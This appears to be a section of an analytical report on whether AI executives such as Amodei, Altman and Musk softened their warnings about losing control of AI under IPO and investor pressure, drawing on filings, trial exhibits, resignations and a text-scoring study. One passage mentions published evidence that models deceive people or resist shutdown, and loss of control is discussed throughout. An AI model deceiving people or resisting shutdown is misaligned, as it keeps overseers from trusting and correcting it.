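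Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that Anthropic reserves the right to delay, restrict access to or withhold a model, deciding case by case. Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are already creating the danger, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Sharma calls these safeguards substantive, but wants investors to ask whether they would withstand the financial pressure of a delay.

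Anthropic's prospectus was milder than its executives' speeches, and Amodei was bluntest when nobody was compelling him to speak. A prospectus far more frightening than the speeches would have supported the commercial explanation. The weaker language for investors does look like softer messaging, and a wish to seem normal to shareholders may well have shaped it. But those shareholders could also read the September essay, which was free and much shorter, so the prospectus was a poor way to keep the danger from them.

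### Eighty-three dollars a share

Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a separate private sale brought in another $26 billion, according to NPR. The shares rose 17% on their first day, 19 November (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), and the company was valued at $1.75 trillion that evening (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Trading has been volatile since.

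The sale shows that a company can tell the public its product might endanger humanity and still raise more money than any company before it. Nobody knows what investors would have paid without the warnings, so the sale doesn't show how much money they cost Anthropic. If the warnings had lowered the price by 2%, Anthropic would have given up about $1.7 billion on the offering. That is more than most companies ever raise, but it would have been impossible to detect in a share price that rose 17% in a day.

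The first-day rise is an especially poor guide to how the warnings affected the share price. Banks usually price an IPO somewhat below what they think buyers will pay, so that early investors make a profit. The 17% jump shows that buyers were willing to pay more than the banks' price, whatever had gone into setting it. Investors had also heard the warnings from Amodei for years, had read about the draft in September and had been able to study the final text for three weeks, so any discount for the warnings would already have been in the $83 offer price.

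The buyers were also self-selected. Anthropic sold only about a twentieth of the company, so it needed just enough willing investors to buy that much. A pension fund whose trustees found the risk factors intolerable would have stayed away, and its absence would not have affected the price as long as other buyers took its place.

Share prices can hardly reflect the risk of extinction. If there were a 10% chance that AI would destroy everything, an Anthropic share otherwise worth $100 would be worth $90 on average, but so would a $100 share in a supermarket chain, and an investor would gain nothing by moving money from one to the other. If the 10% chance were instead of an accident that ruined only Anthropic, its share would fall to $90 while the supermarket's stayed at $100. Investors therefore have reason to care about lawsuits, government bans and embarrassing break-ins, but little financial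 reason to distinguish companies that might cause extinction from those that won't.

Ordinary business news moved estimates of Anthropic's value. Mowshowitz notes that before the listing, estimates on prediction markets fell by about 4% when reports of slower third-quarter growth came out. No comparable figure exists for the risk factors, which Anthropic published with its accounts and governance plans. A cleaner test would compare Anthropic's share price with other AI companies' after an unexpected warning from Amodei on a day with little other news. His November announcements don't provide such a test because they came with a delay to a model and its sales.

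### What Amodei and his colleagues said afterwards

Once the shares were trading, executives had a daily price to watch, but shareholders had little power to silence them. According to the cover of Anthropic's filing, the seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Trust elects a majority of the board. Public shareholders can't dismiss Amodei for gloomy talk, but they can sell their shares. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, quoted by NPR, expects the price to react when a safety decision hurts profits and investors to press the company about it.

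A falling price would also hurt the staff. NPR reports that 5,300 people hold an estimated $232 billion combined, or about $44 million each on average, though founders and early employees presumably raise that average if they are included. The safety-minded researchers, who were the listeners who rewarded a warning in the worked example, now had a good deal of money that depended on how everyone else reacted to it.

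Amodei still spoke about safety before ringing the opening bell at the Nasdaq exchange. He said there was "a gigantic difference" between how AI would go with little attention to safety and how it would go with an obsession with safety, and that Anthropic was obsessed with it. He said the most difficult safety work was still ahead. He promised that the company would pace its training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" and that they would stay under human control. He also said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure.

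Amodei raised loss of control by name at a stock exchange, in front of investors, who are supposed to dislike hearing about it. He also promised more than the prospectus did. If Mowshowitz read that document correctly, Anthropic had told buyers that it would not slow down alone, but Amodei attached no condition about rivals when he spoke at the bell. His speech gave shareholders fair warning of delays, but the written policy leaves Anthropic far more room to rush a release than the speech did. Only the written text was part of the offer that investors accepted.

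On CNBC the same day, Amodei called the conflict between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared the industry to a driver who had been going 60 miles an hour and could suddenly go 200. According to Huamani, he suggested, "Maybe let's only drive at 90 miles an hour", and using the rest of the gain to build models properly. Ninety is less than half the car's new top speed but 50% faster than before, so a company could pace itself in this sense and still speed up. That is at least consistent with METR's finding, published two weeks earlier, that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

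Daniela Amodei sounded more conventional. She told CNBC that the founders thought AI could have "incredible economic value and impact", and that they had wanted a legal structure that made them balance this with building things that are good for people. She did not mention catastrophe, but she was explaining the company's status as a public benefit corporation, and she and her brother may simply have divided the topics between them.

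Neither of them much impressed people who had long worried about AI. On the day of the listing, *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes had signed a statement against Anthropic. Nine days later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described the company as losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it. Outside its San Francisco headquarters, a protester held up a sign that read "I urge you to urge me to stop," a line delivered by a comedian playing Amodei on *Saturday Night Live*.

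## Insider accounts, comparisons between companies and rival explanations

Speeches, filings and funding dates can show when an executive's wording changed, but rarely why. People inside the companies are better placed to know, and several, most of whom worked at OpenAI, have described pressure over what they could say or publish.

### Exit agreements and unpublished research

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released former staff from the promise.

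The agreements are the most direct link anyone has found between money and silence at an AI company, but they put pressure on what staff say rather than on what executives say. They also make the lack of earlier testimony less informative, because a researcher who had heard Altman sound more worried in private than in public would have risked a large part of their savings by saying so after leaving.

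Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 without signing its non-disparagement agreement. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said communications staff had growing influence. This pressure on research bears more directly on loss of control than most insider accounts do, because OpenAI's AGI safety researchers mainly studied how to control future systems. But communications staff worry about regulators and newspapers as well as customers, so his account does not establish whose reaction they feared.

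Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left that October. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quoted his complaint that he could no longer easily publish on "all the topics that are important to me". Fortune (2024) connected this complaint with an earlier quarrel between Altman and OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution. Altman told colleagues that such criticism from a director was damaging while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. In this case an executive did press someone about a publication, and his stated concern was a regulator.

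A commercial motive is easier to see in OpenAI's research on jobs. In December 2025 WIRED cited four people who said the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. This reluctance contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Gizmodo reported that one of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope.

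OpenAI did publish on the subject afterwards. According to Morningstar, its economists estimated in April 2026 that 18% of US jobs faced a "relatively higher risk" of elimination in the near term, though they thought most of these were more likely to change or multiply than to disappear. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warned against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". A company trying to hide bad news would be unlikely to publish the 18% figure, which is close to 29 million jobs. Still, the study is more reassuring than alarming, and only the team's unpublished drafts could show whether anyone had steered it that way.

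Two researchers who resigned in February 2026 complained about commercial pressure, though not about how executives talk. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, because she expected the revenue to weaken the company's promises about them.

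When Coxon left Anthropic in September, he said that executives tone down their fear for the press. This supports the idea that they are more worried than they sound. But investors, customers, legislators and executives' own neighbours all read the press, so his remark doesn't show which audience made them careful. An executive may also tone down a fear simply to avoid sounding mad.

### A memo from the head of sales

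A memo to OpenAI's staff from Denise Dresser, the company's chief revenue officer, comes closer than any other document to connecting sales with talk of danger. Platformer reported the memo in April 2026. Dresser, who was promoting OpenAI's turn towards business customers, wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and restriction, and on the belief that an elite few should control AI. She added, "Our positive message will win over time."

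OpenAI's revenue chief therefore thought that optimism would help the company beat a more worried rival. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI companies spread fear to increase sales. It also suggests a plausible way for commercial pressure to soften what executives say, since a revenue chief who believes this will want the chief executive to sound cheerful.

However, the memo does not show that Dresser influenced Altman. She treated the positive message as something OpenAI already had, and the quoted passages do not mention loss of control. Her theory of what customers want also matched the market poorly at the time. In April 2026, Anthropic, with its supposedly fearful story, passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp's figures.

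### Musk v. OpenAI

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over messages not written for publication. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024 along with Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. A jury in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony in the spring of 2026 and rejected his claims after deliberating for two hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the nine jurors found Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

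Altman's testimony was more useful than the verdict. He told the court that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). OpenAI had already said in its announcements that it changed its legal form because it needed capital, and Altman confirmed this under oath.

Brockman's private notes from 2017 reveal more about motives. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote that September, while negotiating with Musk over control of a possible for-profit company. In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that they could not say they were committed to this if they were going to change course three months later. Fortune (2026) called the notes the most damaging evidence of its kind. They show Brockman considering his own fortune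 and worrying that an assurance might be false, but the assurance was about OpenAI's legal form, not the dangers of AI.

Other exhibits show the founders tailoring a public message to an audience. In December 2015, while drafting OpenAI's launch announcement, Musk wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The next month, Demis Hassabis objected that it was dangerous to praise open-source AI so freely. Ilya Sutskever then told Musk and Altman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was currently the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." These messages appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a catalogue of the exhibits.

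Sutskever's message is the best documentary evidence available for the two-audience model. To attract recruits, OpenAI stressed openness in public while its founders privately expected to abandon it. But this was six years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no customers and was funded by donations.

The early emails also suggest that the founders' fear of AI was sincere. Altman told Musk in June 2015 that safety "should be a first-class requirement". In October he proposed a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk wrote in November that AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat". They said much the same in public, so their warnings did not begin as a way to sell a product, although the warnings may have helped with recruitment.

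None of the exhibits catalogued up to 1 May 2026 shows an executive softening a warning about losing control of AI to suit investors or customers, and neither do the resignations, the exit agreements or Dresser's memo. But the trial was unlikely to produce such evidence. The judge told lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, SecurityWeek reported, and did not allow Stuart Russell, an AI researcher testifying for Musk, to mention a catastrophic or extinction event, according to The Mendocino Voice. The lawyers had little reason to present messages about such warnings, and most of the exhibits date from before OpenAI had anything to sell.

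### Fourteen texts, scored by sentence

Another approach is to measure what executives write. Pérez-Urbina began with 19 people who direct the funding or development of AI and collected 32 of their essays, opinion articles and book chapters. He kept two texts by each of the seven most prolific authors, all published between 2017 and early 2025. The seven are Altman, Amodei, Suleyman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

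He was looking for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled sentences with codes, such as one for promising a utopian future and another for acknowledging a risk. He counted each code per thousand words and weighted it 1 or 2, giving 2 to ideas he considered central or especially forceful. A text's score is the weighted total of sentences that favour the doctrine minus that of sentences that oppose it, so a higher score means more faith in technology.

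Altman's "The Intelligence Age" was among the highest-scoring texts. Amodei's remarks on Anthropic's scaling policy at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 scored unusually low. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, and four of those five also became more one-sided.

This is weak evidence of a general drift towards boosterism. If each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the seven would rise about 23% of the time. With only two texts per author, a change of topic can also be mistaken for a change of mind. Amodei's two texts are a speech to governments about safety rules and *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what could go right. Altman wrote both of his within about two months in 2024, and his score went from moderately to extremely favourable. His beliefs and OpenAI's finances are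 unlikely to have changed that much in that time. Pérez-Urbina himself warns that such differences may reflect the occasion and the audience.

The scores are an even worse guide to talk of losing control. Acknowledging a risk counts against the doctrine with a weight of 1. Proposing a remedy has a weight of 2, which counts for the doctrine if the remedy is mainly technical and against it if the remedy is something else, such as a law. The table applies these rules to an invented essay of 2,000 words.

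| What the essay contains | For the doctrine | Against it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about danger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten sentences warning that AI may escape control | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| The same ten, plus ten proposing technical safety research | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| The same ten, plus ten proposing laws | 0 | 15 | −15 |

An executive who starts warning about runaway AI and recommends alignment research can therefore score as more of a booster than one who never mentions the risk. This makes some sense for Pérez-Urbina's purpose, which was to measure faith in technology, but a rising score doesn't show that executives are warning less. He also devised and applied the codes himself, and another reader might have labelled many sentences differently.

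Pichai's pair of texts is the most useful here. His tone went from slightly sceptical in 2020, when he explained why Google wanted regulation, to strongly favourable in 2025. Google's parent company sold to businesses and had public shareholders in both years, so a new dependence on customers or capital can't explain the change. The texts end in early 2025, so they don't include Amodei's two long warnings of 2026.

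### Executives of established companies

If customers and shareholders dislike hearing about loss of control, executives who have long had many of both should be the least likely to talk about it. Most of these executives have been dismissive or silent.

| Executive | Occasion | What he said about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Interview, 2016 | Fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid |
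| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | 2018 | The idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped" |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | *60 Minutes*, April 2023 | Humanity might at some point lose control of the technology |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | WIRED, June 2023 | He was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | *The New Yorker*, November 2023 | He had never worried about the technology |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | Letter to shareholders, April 2024 | Great benefits, with no mention of extinction |

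The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by contrast, all signed the extinction statement in 2023. This comparison weakens the theory that such warnings are good advertising, because Nvidia and Microsoft had as much to gain as anyone from making AI sound powerful. It fits the commercial explanation better, but Zuckerberg and Bezos dismissed the danger years before their companies had chatbots to sell. As with IBM in 2023, the difference may therefore predate the commercial pressure.

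There is one reported case of an executive trying to get a warning about AI takeover softened. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down such talk. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers might conclude that companies like Facebook would harm the world. His motive was commercial in a broad sense, but he was trying to avoid regulation rather than reassure a customer or investor.

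Public ownership has not kept every executive quiet. Kevin Scott signed the extinction statement as Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Hassabis runs a subsidiary of Google's parent. Mustafa Suleyman signed it as the head of a start-up and joined Microsoft in March 2024, a rare case of an executive moving from a private company to a public one. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that might run away from people. Nadella, who was not worried in 2023, backed Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026. Microsoft was publicly owned throughout, so something else must have changed his tone.

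### Musk before and after SpaceX's listing

Musk has warned about losing control of AI for longer than any other executive discussed here, saying in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". His rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June, so we can compare what he said before and after.

In late April 2026, while SpaceX was preparing its share sale, Musk said in court that superhuman AI might one day kill everyone. A week earlier, Wang (2026) had reported for Reuters on warnings to investors in SpaceX's draft filing. The planned IPO evidently did not stop Musk from speaking about the danger, although the warning also helped his case against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied in cross-examination that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as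 AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). One exhibit gives this some support. It shows that in December 2016 Musk told associates that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because it lacked urgency in its race with DeepMind.

SpaceX presented itself to investors mainly as an AI business. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that AI made up 93% of the market the company said it could pursue, most of it in sales to businesses. If commercial pressure explains executives' softer talk, such a company should be careful about frightening people.

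SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns investors that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of Grok, xAI's chatbot, may produce explicit images or misinformation. It also describes investigations into sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, and an Irish inquiry into personal data. These are ordinary risks of product misuse and regulatory fines, whereas Musk had described something much worse to the court a month earlier.

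The investigations had already begun and SpaceX had to disclose them, so the contrast is less damning than it looks. Wang found the opposite contrast on SpaceX's plans for data centres in orbit and settlements on Mars, where the draft filing was far more cautious than Musk was in public. The quiet period explains little about what SpaceX chose to discuss, because The Information described publicity that most companies would avoid at such a time, including an appearance by the rapper Nicki Minaj in a launch video.

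Before SpaceX published its prospectus, some former OpenAI staff sent prospective shareholders a letter, described by Encode, about "unpriced risks" at xAI and its poor safety record. They evidently believed that investors would treat safety concerns as a reason to pay less or ask questions, as the commercial explanation also assumes.

Three months after the listing, Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. He now had public shareholders, but his view had changed little since March 2023. He may also have had a commercial reason to agree, since a slowdown can help a company that is trying to catch up. His record therefore offers little support for the idea that going public makes executives say less about AI's dangers, and somewhat more for the idea that they notice those dangers most readily at competing companies.

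### Other things that changed at the same time

Investment in AI passed $100 billion worldwide in 2024. Over roughly the same period, American politics turned against AI safety, Chinese models improved and OpenAI recovered from the dismissal of its chief executive. Pérez-Urbina attributes the more enthusiastic writing of 2024 and 2025 to several of these causes together. They overlapped too much for their effects to be separated by dates alone, but each would leave somewhat different evidence.

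The softer talk may also reflect a change of politics in Washington. Early in 2025, the Trump administration replaced President Biden's order on AI safety with one about "removing barriers to American leadership in AI". That February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Politics may explain Pichai's enthusiastic 2025 text, which was about the same summit, since Google hardly needed to raise money. It may also explain why Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023 and for a light touch two years later, but it can't explain "The Intelligence Age", which he published before the election. Capital would be the better explanation if the heads of European AI companies also became milder whenever they raised money, and politics would be if only American executives became milder, and only after January 2025.

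Rivalry with China, rather than commercial pressure, may explain why executives talk less about losing control of AI. Altman argued in *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that the question was whether democracies or authoritarian governments would control AI. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which convinced many people that America's lead was small. An executive who accepts both points may come to see delay as more dangerous than a mistake, and stop talking about runaway systems. The argument about China is also older than OpenAI's need for investors on today's scale. In July 2017 Musk emailed Brockman and Sutskever that China would do whatever it took to get their technology, and that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and outlined a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then a government project. If the rivalry is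 the real reason, executives should soften their language after a strong Chinese release even when they are not raising money. A bank buying software has little interest in the rivalry, so an executive who avoids the subject of control only with customers probably has another motive.

**The board crisis.** Many people in the industry blamed Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 on directors who were too afraid of AI, so talk of catastrophe may have become embarrassing. Fortune (2026) notes that Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified at the trial, where much of the evidence about the dismissal concerned whether Altman could be trusted. Such embarrassment should have affected OpenAI more than its rivals and begun suddenly that month, but Altman's tone had started to soften earlier. In an interview shortly before his dismissal, he said, "I actually don't think we're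 all going to go extinct." The crisis is also hard to separate from financial pressure, because OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion and stood to lose a great deal if the company collapsed.

Critics, among them Vance and Senator Ted Cruz, have accused AI companies of using fear to win favourable regulation. An executive tired of this accusation might stop making dramatic predictions but keep publishing careful evidence that models deceive people or resist shutdown. An executive worried about alarming customers would want to publish less of that evidence too, because customers' security staff read it. Anthropic kept publishing such results throughout its fundraising, which suggests that alarming customers was not its main concern.

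Altman also had a personal reason to want calm in the spring of 2026. In April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Platformer reported that Altman responded with an essay that called fear of AI "justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Six weeks later, when OpenAI was about to file for its IPO, he told the bank conference in Sydney that he no longer expected a jobs apocalypse. Either the IPO or the attack could explain his softer tone. If it was the attack, we would expect him to have softened his public statements but remained as blunt as before in closed meetings with investors.

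Altman and Amodei may have softened their talk because they sincerely changed their minds. They know more about AI than they did in 2023, and some of what they learned was reassuring. Models mostly do what people ask, and society adapted to ChatGPT without a catastrophe. Both men became more alarmed when the news turned bad in the summer of 2026, as sincere people would. If they were sincere, they should also have told every audience the same thing. Amodei didn't do so on jobs, since he gave bankers and the public different emphases within weeks, but the one report of what he told investors privately about catastrophe matches his essays.

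Private messages would be the best evidence of whether executives believe what they say in public. The emails from 2015 show that Altman was then as worried in private as he was in public. Similar messages from the weeks around September 2024, when he published "The Intelligence Age" and closed a $6.6 billion funding round, would show whether he was still worried but no longer writing about it.
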